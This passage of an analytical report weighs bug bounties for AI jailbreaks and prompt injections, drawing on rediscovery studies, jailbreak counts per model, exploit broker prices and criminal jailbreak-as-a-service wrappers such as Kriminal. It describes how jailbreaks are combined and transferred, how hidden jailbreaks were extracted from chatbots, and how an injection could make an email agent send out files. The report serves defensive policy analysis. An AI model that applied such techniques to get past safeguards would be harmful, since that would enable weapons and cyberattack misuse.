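Atefi and colleagues also found that a flaw was most likely to be rediscovered in the first few days. The chance then fell quickly and stayed low for a long time. They calculated each day's chance using only flaws that were still unpatched, so patching alone doesn't explain the fall. They think a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for years.

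An invented example shows how the same product can have both a high and a low rediscovery rate. Suppose researchers have just reported 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each month, somebody else has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. Other people will find about 11 of the 100 in the first month. After six months, nearly all the flaws not yet rediscovered are hard, and the monthly rate is only about 1%. Herr and colleagues mostly measured those early months, while a private stockpile contains many flaws that have already gone longer than that without being rediscovered.

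The RAND lifetimes are also open to dispute. Brown, of the security firm Exodus, told Motherboard that zero-days last about a year on average and three years at most. And if every flaw faced the same constant risk, RAND's average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public each year, but RAND reports 5.7%. The two figures evidently measure different things. The longer-term gap between RAND and the other studies may therefore be smaller than it looks.

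For easy flaws, these results favour premise 2, that firms can remove flaws before attackers make full use of them. Somebody else may well find an easy flaw within weeks, so the firm is racing to remove it first. For hard flaws, the results favour premise 5, that the stock of flaws is too large for one purchase to matter. However, a hard flaw that stays secret for years is worth more to a buyer who wants to use it, and it may do more damage if an attacker finds it.

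Atefi and colleagues also found signs that searching uses up the easy flaws. In Chromium, 198 outside reporters worked on development releases, where flaws stayed open for an average of 12 days. Stable releases had 1,297 outside reporters and flaws stayed open for 81 days, yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. In Firefox, development releases had fewer outside reporters but a higher rediscovery rate. They conclude that flaws are easier to find in development releases and that testers remove many of the easy ones before the public gets the software. This evidence is indirect, partly because Firefox's development flaws also stayed open longer, but it is hard to explain if the supply of flaws never shrinks.

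### Whether attackers find what bounty hunters find

Most of the rediscoveries in these studies were by people who reported the flaw. Buying a flaw protects nobody if only honest researchers would have found it.

Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. The most frequent weakness among them was a common type of memory error, which bounty hunters also reported often. But all the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports, and the component that attackers exploited most often appeared relatively rarely in those reports. So bounty hunters find some of the same kinds of flaws that attackers use, but also spend a lot of effort on flaws that attackers do not use. The samples of exploited flaws are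 small and exclude any attack that nobody detected.

There is even less evidence about governments. Herr and colleagues mention five serious flaws exploited by hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Someone had already found one in use, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into this because nobody outside the agency knows how large its full collection of flaws was.

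It is also unclear whether the most severe flaws are rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that duplicates occurred for 16.9% of flaws in its top severity tier and 28.1% in the next. Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws in both browsers were rediscovered more often than less severe ones, and suggest that higher rewards may be part of the reason. A large bounty sends many people after the same kind of flaw, which can raise the measured rediscovery rate.

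All these figures predate AI models that are good at finding software flaws. Herr and colleagues note that two people using the same testing tool may well find the same flaw, and that criminals can also use a widely available tool. If bounty hunters and attackers now search with the same few AI models, they may find the same flaws more often than the older studies suggest. Each purchase would then be more useful, but the lab would have less time to repair the flaw.

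### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, can roughly estimate how many flaws nobody has found.

Suppose two teams separately attack the same model. One finds 40 jailbreaks and the other finds 30, with 6 in common. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 40, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all the jailbreaks in the model, the total is 30 / 0.15 = 200. The teams have found 64 different jailbreaks between them, so about 136 remain.

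This estimate is too low if some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. Say the model has 100 easy jailbreaks and 1,000 hard ones. The first team finds 30 easy and 10 hard, and the second finds 20 easy and 10 hard. They should have about 6 easy jailbreaks in common and almost no hard ones. The formula then gives about 200, which is roughly the number of easy jailbreaks plus a few of the hard ones, although the true total is 1,100.

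Teams that learned from the same online forums will also overlap too much, which again makes the estimate too low, while teams that divide up the work will overlap too little and make it too high. Luck also affects the estimate when the overlap is so small. With three jailbreaks in common the estimate would be 400, and with twelve it would be 100.

A lab could try this using duplicates from its own bounty, but both groups would have to attack the same version of the model. If the lab fixed the first group's jailbreaks as they came in, the second group could not find them again, and the pool would look far too large. The lab would also need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks count as the same.

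### How many jailbreaks a model has

That rule matters a great deal in the research behind Gleave's statement that two of four leading models had tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code and online communities. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester designed another 500 combinations. In July 2026 the team had results for the main models of four companies.

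The tests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each combination first faced eight harmful requests per subject. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half faced the full set of 72. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

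| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably a little low. When people checked 600 of the automatic grader's decisions, they found it had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes.

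The 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If 6.3% of them work on Grok 4.5, as in the random sample, the model has over six million universal jailbreaks of this kind alone. This estimate is rough because Timm and colleagues did not sample all the combinations evenly. Still, a bounty that paid for each combination could never noticeably reduce the number left to find in such a model.

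But those millions of jailbreaks share a small number of ingredients. Timm and colleagues allow for this when they estimate how hard a model is to break. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of ingredients they share, divided by the number of different ingredients in the pair, leaving out any ingredient that every jailbreak contains. Two jailbreaks with four ingredients each, three of them shared, have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. Ten equally successful jailbreaks count as ten if none overlap, but as only 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.6), or about 1.6, if every pair has an overlap of 0.6. By that measure, blocking one shared ingredient could stop most of the ten jailbreaks.

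The random and expert combinations also tended to succeed against the same model in the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weak points that random search had already exposed. If bounty hunters and attackers behave similarly, a report probably reveals something that attackers would find. But both sets of jailbreaks used the same building blocks, so their results were bound to agree to some extent.

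Claude and GPT may still have universal jailbreaks despite the zeros. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work, or 300,000 out of 100 million. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be especially effective against strong defences. It found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had already found one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

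### Whether jailbreaks work on other models

An attacker who wants help with a weapon can use any model that will give it. Even if OpenAI bought every jailbreak for its model, that attacker might switch to Grok. So one lab's bounty can make its own model much harder to misuse without doing much for public safety, unless that model gives considerably better help than the alternatives.

Timm and colleagues ran the same combinations on all four models and found that jailbreaks transfer unevenly. None of the 385 expert combinations that were universal on Grok 4.5 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some building blocks consistently raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini and across subjects, while others helped only in some cases.

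A report is most valuable to the public when several models share the weakness and every affected company hears about it. But the labs' NDAs may prevent the finder from telling the other companies.

### How far a fix reaches

Some fixes block only a particular wording. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied from the internet to work poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they kept the underlying mechanisms and wrote new versions. Many of these worked on Grok and Gemini. They did not publish a comparison with the original prompts, so it is unclear how much the rewriting helped.

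The expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Whatever SpaceXAI changed seems to have blocked all the tested techniques for biology but left many of them usable for chemistry or cyberattacks. Nobody outside the company knows whether the change was a response to reported jailbreaks.

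The broadest protection seems to come from several defences working together. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to more than a year of repeated work on layered safeguards, which supports premise 6, that lasting repairs come from redesign. Individual reports still have some use. Timm's team recommends turning each jailbreak testers find into a template for many future tests, and Anthropic's filter experiment started from attacks that people had already found.

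A lab could directly measure how many other jailbreaks a fix stops. Before repairing a newly reported jailbreak, it could set aside 100 others that still work, keep them out of the filter's training data, and run them again after the fix. If 30 of them now fail, the lab has paid for one report and removed 31 jailbreaks. Over time this would show which reports were worth most, and the lab could pay extra for those that reveal new mechanisms, where Rescorla's argument is weakest.

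The lasting benefit of buying a flaw depends on whether the fix carries over to the next model. OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5 for about three months. If a fix does not carry over, the lab may have to buy the same protection again, even if no attacker would have found the jailbreak in those three months.

### Prompt injections

Buying prompt injections one wording at a time looks even less promising, because blocking one hidden instruction still leaves the model unable to separate instructions from data reliably. About 3% of the conversations in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest ended in a successful attack. Successful injections are therefore plentiful, but the figure doesn't measure how many different weaknesses they exploited, since some may have been the same idea in slightly different words.

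A developer can also limit what an agent can do. Suppose an assistant reads its user's email and can send files to anyone. An attacker could word an injection in countless ways to make it forward a private document. If the developer requires the user's approval before the assistant sends a file to a new address, all those injections fail unless the attacker can also trick the user into approving. There are far fewer dangerous actions than wordings, and a bounty can help the developer find actions it has overlooked. Reports of such actions resemble reports of ordinary software flaws, so the software evidence on rediscovery is more likely to apply to them.

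Someone looking for help with a weapon can pick the weakest model available, but someone who wants to steal a particular person's files has to attack whichever assistant that person uses. A lab that fixes an injection flaw therefore protects its own users, even if other companies' assistants remain vulnerable. Thieves who do not care whom they rob may move on to those companies' users.

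## Whether finders could earn more by selling to someone else

A person who has just found a flaw can compare two sums of money:

- **Reporting** pays the reward multiplied by the chance that the firm accepts the report, plus whatever public credit is worth to the finder.
- **Selling** pays the price per buyer multiplied by the number of buyers the seller can reach before somebody fixes the flaw, minus expected losses from fraud and prosecution.

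Premise 3, that a legal reward competes with illicit ones, matters only if the illicit reward is large enough to tempt a finder. Illicit buyers can pay millions of dollars for an exploit that takes over an iPhone. Criminals mostly get jailbreaks as part of cheap subscriptions, and someone who finds a jailbreak would struggle to earn much by selling it.

### What brokers offer for software exploits

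Most grey-market sales are secret, but a few brokers advertise prices. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists one broker's 2024 prices by target. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the same broker's highest offer is $9 million for a chain of exploits that takes over a phone through a text message without the owner touching anything. Advanced Security Solutions, a broker that opened in the United Arab Emirates in August 2025, offers up to $20 million for a way to hack any phone by text message, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025).

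Operation Zero, a Russian broker, had already raised its top price for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, and SecurityWeek reports that it described the end user as "a non-NATO country". SecurityWeek also reports that the broker offered up to $4 million in March 2025 for an exploit of the messaging service Telegram.

| Target | Highest advertised price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Any phone, by text message | $20 million | Advanced Security Solutions, 2025 |
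| iPhone or Android phone | $20 million | Operation Zero, 2023 |
| Phone, by text message | $9 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| iPhone | $7 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| Android phone | $5 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | $5 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| Telegram | $4 million | Operation Zero, 2025 |
| Safari browser | $3.5 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| Chrome browser | $3 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
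| iPhone | $2 million before bonuses | Apple's own bounty, 2025 |

Crowdfense's top price for an iPhone exploit is three and a half times Apple's. The gap narrows if the finder qualifies for Apple's bonuses, which can more than double the reward, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program*.

Broker prices have risen fast. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered up to $1 million for an iPhone exploit. Crowdfense offered $3 million in 2018 and $7 million in 2024. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* attributes the rise to growing demand and better security on modern devices. In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for an Android exploit ($2.5 million) than for an iPhone one ($2 million) for the first time, citing improvements in Android's security (Paganini, 2019). By 2024 Crowdfense was again offering more for iPhone exploits. If prices rise with difficulty, jailbreaks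 should also become more expensive as labs improve their safeguards, provided somebody wants to buy them.

### What the price lists leave out

Brokers pay their maximum advertised prices only for a complete product. Ellis distinguishes the flaw itself from an exploit primitive (a proven way to do something useful with the flaw), a full chain of exploits, and access to a target's data. Bounty programs usually pay for flaws, while the famous broker prices are for chains. A researcher who has found one flaw in a phone's video decoder may need months more work, and possibly other people's flaws, to build a $7 million product.

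The few sales with known prices are much smaller. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists an iPhone exploit that a US government contractor bought in 2012 for $250,000. The middleman took 15%, which left the developer with $212,500. The same list shows how much bids can vary, since Miller declined $10,000 from another agency for the Linux exploit that drew the $80,000 conditional offer.

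Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an employee of a US defence contractor, stole eight zero-day exploits from the company and sold them to the broker Operation Zero for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. He received about $160,000 per exploit, while Operation Zero was advertising prices of up to $20 million. The difference doesn't prove that the advertised price was false, because the exploits may have been for less valuable targets and a thief is in a poor position to bargain.

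Williams received a prison sentence of more than seven years. Most finders run less legal risk, because they have not stolen a trade secret from an employer. But on 24 February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Sanctions of this kind generally bar Americans from doing business with those sanctioned, so an American finder can no longer legally sell even their own discovery to Operation Zero.

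Finders who work for the exploit industry can also face lawsuits. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-hacking tools to police, sued a former contractor and a rival firm in July 2026. Magnet alleges that the contractor passed on a secret flaw in iPhone chips and that the flaw then appeared on the rival's blog.

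Some buyers may be unable to pay the prices they advertise. IRIS C2, a company in Virginia, advertises between $10,000 and $7 million for exploits. Krebs on Security (2026) found that the two men behind it had pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud and had previously run fake intelligence companies. One of them claimed to have about 40 employees and mentioned federal contracts but would not give specifics. A contracting database showed no direct government contracts. The company's top price is higher than Apple's $2 million, but that doesn't mean selling to it would pay more, because it may not have the money.

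Legal contests are a safer place to sell exploits. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, paid out over $1.2 million in October 2026, including $560,000 for exploits of Google's Pixel 10 phone (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). Its targets included AI infrastructure and coding tools.

Other finders give their flaws away. Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* (2026) describes a researcher who posted a collection of zero-days online and promised more. Nobody can now sell the published flaws as secrets. The newsletter predicts that such incidents will become more common because AI tools now produce more findings than some researchers care to report one by one.

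### Selling the same exploit many times

Criminals pay far less per copy than brokers do, but they don't expect to be the only customer. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian criminal forum that he calls RuMarket. The administrators checked applicants' backgrounds, and Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity before they let him in. He then collected data on trade from July 2010 to April 2017.

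He found 89 exploits in 38 packages, after excluding sellers whom the forum had banned or labelled as cheats. A package might be a single exploit that the buyer adapts, malware containing an exploit, or an exploit kit. An exploit kit is a web server that attacks visitors' computers, and criminals rent it by the week or month. Standalone packages cost up to $8,000 and averaged about $3,000. Exploit kits averaged about $700 for a typical rental and contained about seven exploits each, so they were by far the cheapest way to get an exploit.

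RuMarket also had ways to deal with the fraud that makes flaws hard to trade. Most sellers used the forum's escrow service, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied. Administrators also punished cheats, and they blocked one seller, who wanted $3,000 for an exploit, because a demonstration of the flaw was already public.

Allodi puts the median price of an exploit on the criminal market at about $2,000 and compares it with Google's bounties for Chrome flaws, most of which were $1,000 or less at the time. He concludes that criminal prices were similar to legal ones or higher. A firm will buy a flaw only once, and he concludes that a seller with several buyers might earn more on the criminal market.

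But the two prices are for different things, since Google paid for flaws it did not know about, while RuMarket's sellers mostly offered exploits for flaws that vendors had already disclosed. Half of the new standalone exploits appeared more than 75 days after disclosure. In a random sample of 19 advertisements, only one offered a zero-day, and Allodi found no evidence that it sold. A RuMarket seller may therefore never have been able to claim a bounty. Someone who did find a flaw could even collect the vendor's bounty for reporting it and later sell an exploit to criminals who attack unpatched computers.

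How long an exploit can still be sold after a patch depends on how quickly people update their software. In Allodi's statistical model, an exploit's price falls by about 5% for Microsoft products and about 61% for Java each time its age doubles, but the model is based on only 39 exploits, five of them for Java. A jailbreak of a hosted model has no resale value once the provider fixes it, because the fix reaches every user at once.

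### What criminals pay for AI

Criminals can rent AI that helps with phishing, malware and fraud. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed academic study of this trade, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground forums and marketplaces between November 2022 and October 2023. It found 14 paid services, as well as 198 free ones on two public websites that host chatbots. The paid services cost between $5 and $199 a month, while a conventional piece of malware on the same kind of forum cost $399.

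Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT, the best-known service, and counted 84 payments totaling $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This is rare evidence of what customers paid, but it does not show that they got anything for their money. The researchers also paid WormGPT and two other services, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and never received access. Other WormGPT customers reported the same problem.

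This money may not have paid for any jailbreaks. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the first WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a freely available model that anyone could modify. Its revenue is therefore evidence that criminals would pay for an unrestricted AI model, but not that they would pay someone who had broken a leading lab's safeguards.

Many later services do use jailbreaks. They are usually wrappers, websites that add a jailbreak to each customer's message and forward it to another company's model. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one that appeared on a criminal forum in February 2025 and used Grok. By the end of that year, Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, called jailbreak-as-a-service the dominant approach. They found no services with competitive models of their own.

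In *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (2026), the security firm ThreatDown examined one of these wrappers, Kriminal, a subscription service that had denied being a jailbreak on top of another company's model. Researchers found Grok named as the main model in Kriminal's code, and the chatbot also said it was Grok when they asked. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that this evidence is weaker, since the chatbot did not confirm it and the code did not show how Kriminal got access to Claude.

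| Service | Price | Model behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | From €60 a month; €5,000 for a private copy | GPT-J, freely available | Enterprise Security Tech |
| XXXGPT (2023) | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5, jailbroken | Lin and colleagues |
| Xanthorox (2025) | $300 a month | Probably Google's Gemini | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
| KawaiiGPT (2025) | Free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
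| Kriminal (2026) | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mostly Grok | ThreatDown |

Criminals also buy stolen accounts and API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) shows several for sale on forums but gives no prices. A stolen account lets the user send forbidden requests under someone else's name and at their expense, but it does not switch off the model's safeguards, so it mostly complements a jailbreak rather than replacing it.

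Rapid7 warns that prices in this trade are volatile and that hype, fraud and rebranding affect them. Entry-level services cost little, but some advanced ones cost thousands of dollars. At the bottom of the market, criminals often just use free tools or stolen accounts.

### Why the growth figures need care

Most recent figures come from companies that sell protection against the threat they are measuring. These companies have little reason to publicise a month when not much happened, though that does not make their figures wrong.

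Download counts can also mislead. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) reports 22 million downloads in 30 days of models whose names advertise a lack of restrictions. The firm took some care over the count, merging 15,865 uploads into 6,644 distinct models. But one person or automated system can download a model many times, and people also want unrestricted models for fiction, research and other lawful purposes. ThreatDown also relied on publishers' labels and did not test whether the models answered everything.

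Small markets can also seem to grow very quickly. Lin and colleagues found that listings for paid services rose sixfold in July and August 2023, but only from two to twelve. They obtained working samples of nine services, only four of which were still available by March 2024.

One seller, Kriminal, advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of about eight messages per user. At its standard rate of ten cents a message, those messages would bring in about $1,840. The service may have earned more, because subscribers pay whether or not they use their allowance, but even if these figures are true, they are not evidence of a large business.

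### What keeps the price of a jailbreak down

A jailbreak is usually text, so a customer who sees it can copy it. Sellers of wrappers try to prevent this by keeping the jailbreak on their own servers, with limited success. Of the 182 jailbreaks that Lin and colleagues collected, 127 were visible on public web pages and three were in source code. The team used deceptive prompts to extract the other 52 from chatbots. ThreatDown's researchers got the full instructions for Kriminal's chatbot by asking it for them. Because jailbreaks are so easy to copy, sellers can charge for convenience and model access, but not much for the jailbreak itself.

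A seller also depends on the company whose model the service abuses. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services in the study stopped working, although OpenAI had not retired the models to stop them. Similarly, Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that when malware uses a commercial model to write code during an attack, the AI company can disable the malware everywhere by revoking its API key.

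Every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model also sends the jailbreak to the developer, whereas a thief can use a Windows exploit without sending Microsoft a copy. More customers bring in more money but give the lab more chances to notice. But monitoring does not always work. Kriminal added the same block of text to every request, which should have been easy to search for, and it was still operating when ThreatDown examined it. ThreatDown notes that each company in Kriminal's supply chain, from the web host to the payment firm, sees only part of the operation.

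The last limit on price is competition from open-weight models. People can download a model with its restrictions already removed and run it at home, where no company can read their prompts or close their account. ThreatDown compares this with GhostGPT, a criminal subscription that costs about $50 a week and still sends every prompt to a provider that could log it.

Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that none of the free, unrestricted models available for download was as powerful as the modified Gemini that Xanthorox seemed to use. A jailbreak is therefore worth only what the stronger model adds over a free one. Suppose a fraudster would pay up to $60 a month for help from a leading model and up to $45 for help from a weaker one. If the weaker model is free, the fraudster should pay at most $15 a month for a jailbroken service.

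Cisco Talos, a security research group that studied how attackers use AI, saw one attacker switch to an unrestricted version of a model after the original refused a request. The unrestricted version did the work. Most of the attackers Talos observed didn't need to switch, because the model complied once they falsely said they had permission. Attackers have little reason to pay much for a jailbreak if a simple lie works as well.

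### A $25,000 bounty against a criminal subscription

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak and can either report it for $25,000, the reward OpenAI offered until July 2026, or use it to run a subscription service. Apart from the reward and the subscription price, these figures are assumptions:

- The lab has already admitted the finder to its programme, and there is a 60% chance that it accepts the report. Public credit is worth nothing because of the NDA.
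- The service has 100 customers who each pay $99 a month, the price of Kriminal's top tier.
- The jailbreak works for an average of two months before the lab blocks it.
- Access to the model, payment fees and fraud take 30% of revenue.
- There is a 2% chance of a prosecution that would cost the seller the equivalent of $200,000.

Reporting is worth $25,000 × 0.6, or $15,000. The service takes in $19,800 over two months and keeps $13,860 of it. Subtracting $4,000 for the risk of prosecution leaves about $9,900, so reporting pays more. The table changes one assumption at a time.

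| Change | Reporting | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $9,900 |
| The lab accepts only 40% of such reports | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| The bounty is $50,000 | $30,000 | $9,900 |
| The service has 200 customers | $15,000 | $23,700 |
| The jailbreak works for six months | $15,000 | $37,600 |
| The jailbreak works for two weeks | $15,000 | A loss of $500 |

In this example, a lab can discourage finders from selling elsewhere as much by blocking jailbreaks quickly as by paying more for them. Fair grading also matters, because finders will value the reward less if they expect the lab to reject their reports. People the lab won't admit to the bounty program earn nothing by reporting to it, however high the reward.

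The finder could also sell first and report later. If there were a 50% chance that, after one month of sales, nobody had blocked the jailbreak and the finder could still claim the bounty, this plan would be worth about $10,400, which is less than reporting at once.

The comparison favors selling because it attributes all of the service's profit to the new jailbreak. If the operator could have kept 80 of the 100 customers with a free jailbreak or an open-weight model, the new jailbreak adds only 20 customers and about $2,800 over two months. A finder who doesn't want to run a criminal business could not expect an operator to pay more than that. Running the service might bring in more, as WormGPT's $28,325 suggests, but someone willing to do that has little need for a universal jailbreak for a leading model.

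### What could make a jailbreak expensive

Free substitutes lower the price of a jailbreak less when only the strongest models can do what the buyer wants. Cheap services have mostly relied on models that are easy to jailbreak, such as Grok. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the leading Claude or GPT models, so someone who had one would face fewer competing sellers.

Finding software flaws is the clearest example of such a use, because its results already have a market price. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company at first restricted it to trusted defenders. Suppose jailbreaking such a model would raise a skilled team's chance of producing a $5 million phone exploit by two percentage points. The jailbreak would be worth up to $100,000 to that team, four times the bounty in the example above.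 A lab that bases its reward on $99 subscriptions would fail to account for this buyer.

Such a premium might not last. ThreatDown, which sells security services, expects models with comparable abilities to reach criminal marketplaces within about six months of its mid-2026 report. If the forecast is right, a jailbreak for today's strongest model will soon face the same cheap competition as other jailbreaks.

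Biological weapons are a different case because very few people want to make them. A buyer might pay a great deal, but the seller would have to find one without attracting the attention of the police. That may be one reason Anthropic's contractors had found no universal jailbreaks for sale.

### Prompt injections

As with software exploits, a buyer of prompt injections would want other people's data or money. Researchers have already disclosed a flaw, ShadowLeak, that leaked Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent without the user clicking on anything. Weak open-weight models are no substitute for such an attack, because they can help a thief write a phishing email but don't give access to a particular person's mailbox.

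A March 2025 US indictment concerning i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, provides some evidence of what that access is worth. In the indictment, which Ellis cites, the price of a compromised email account ranged from $10,000 to $75,000. Even the lower figure exceeds the $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

Those prices were for finished access to an account, though, and an injection only gives the attacker a chance of getting in. Suppose one target in ten connects the vulnerable assistant to their email, and the injection works on one in five of those people. Each target is then worth between $200 and $1,500 to the attacker. A contractor with a list of 100 such targets could gain between $20,000 and $150,000 if the developer did not notice in time. If the contractor paid the finder even half of that, selling would earn the finder far more than reporting.

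It is hard to tell whether anyone is buying injections. The broker prices above are for phones, browsers and messaging apps, but brokers don't have to advertise everything they want, and a private sale would leave no public trace. Pwn2Own's payments for attacks on AI infrastructure and coding tools are the closest thing to a public market price, but they may have been for ordinary software flaws in those products. A lab could learn more by asking people who report injections whether they have had other offers.

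## Whether bounties turn would-be attackers into reporters

Anthropic expects its bounty to bring in some jailbreaks that people would otherwise have sold or shared. But if attacks fall after a lab opens a bounty, it does not follow that anyone changed their plans. A bounty can affect attacks in at least three ways:

- **Switching.** Someone who would have attacked, or sold the flaw to an attacker, reports it instead. This is attack diversion.
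- **Racing.** People who were never going to attack find a flaw before an attacker does, and the firm fixes it.
- **Training.** People learn skills from the bounty and later use them to attack.

We can't distinguish these effects by counting reports, because a report from a former criminal looks the same as one from a professor. A low rate of misuse among the people a programme trains can also offset a high rate of switching among would-be attackers. Suppose 1,000 people join a programme, 20 of them would otherwise have become attackers, and the reward diverts 10 of those 20. If 1% of the other 980 later misuse what they learned, the programme has created about as many attackers as it diverted.

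### The race model

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model the race. Telang also co-wrote the 2005 model of a vulnerability broker, in which one researcher and one attacker look for the same flaw. The newer model allows any number of each, and the vendor sets the reward. The game has three steps:

1. The vendor chooses a release date and announces its rewards for severe and minor flaws. A later release allows more testing, so a severe flaw is less likely to remain.
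2. Expert reporters and attackers see these choices and decide, at the same time, how hard to look for a severe flaw. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Less skilled reporters look only for minor flaws, which attackers ignore.
3. The first person to find the severe flaw wins. A reporter gets the reward and some reputation, while an attacker gets the proceeds of the attack. Everyone else gets nothing, because the vendor fixes the flaw after either a report or an attack.

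Oyama and colleagues work with a formula from an appendix to the 2024 draft. It amounts to this:

chance of being first = (1 / number of searchers) × (own effort / average effort of the other searchers)

If four reporters and two attackers put in equal effort, each has a one-in-six chance of finding a given severe flaw first, so the attackers find a third of severe flaws first. If a higher reward persuades each reporter to double their effort from 1 to 2 while the attackers stay at 1, the average effort of each attacker's five rivals rises to (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 5, or 1.8. Each attacker's chance then falls to 1/6 × 1/1.8, or 9.3%, and the two attackers together find about 19% of the flaws first.

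The same formula gives each reporter a 20.8% chance and the four together 83.3%, which, added to the attackers' share, makes nearly 102%. Dividing each side's effort by the total effort would make the shares add up to 100% and give the attackers 20%, which is almost the same answer.

The example assumes that attackers don't change their effort when reporters search harder. The same is true in the published paper's main model, where attackers' effort depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals, but not on how hard those rivals search. A higher reward therefore lowers attackers' success only by making reporters search harder. Under the appendix formula, attackers also search less when reporters search more, so their share in the example would fall below 19%.

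In the model, the vendor's most profitable reward for a severe flaw falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of reputation the reporter gains. If an NDA denies a researcher public credit they value at $10,000, the lab should therefore add $5,000 to the reward.

For invitation-only programmes, Gal-Or and colleagues find that the vendor should invite fewer experts than there are attackers. Their formula gives about five experts for ten attackers and about 50 for 100. When more people compete, each has a smaller chance of winning and so puts in less effort. This is an argument for the labs' closed jailbreak programmes, but a weaker one when a lab pays for many different jailbreaks instead of awarding a single prize. A lab also has no good way to count the attackers, which it would need to do to use the formula.

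In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor with a bounty releases its product earlier, when a flaw is more likely to remain, because it can rely on reporters to catch some of what it missed. They expect this in practice only where firms can check reports and deploy fixes quickly. Where this happens, customers could face more flaws, even though attackers find a smaller share of them before reporters do.

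In this model, each person is permanently either a reporter or an attacker, so a higher reward can help reporters win but cannot turn attackers into reporters.

### When hackers can change sides

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, which Zhou and Hui published in *Management Science* in August 2026, drops that restriction. In its model, a firm and a group of hackers search for one flaw. The hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing it, and they report it if the reward at least matches that gain. Every hacker is eligible for the same reward.

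The reward sorts hackers into three groups. Committed attackers could gain more from an attack than from the reward, so they attack anyway. Persuadable hackers would attack without a bounty but prefer the reward. The rest have so little to gain from an attack that they search for flaws only if paid to report them. Zhou and Hui use "attack diversion" for the benefit of winning over persuadable hackers and "protection delegation" for the benefit of having outsiders compete with committed attackers. This section calls the second benefit racing.

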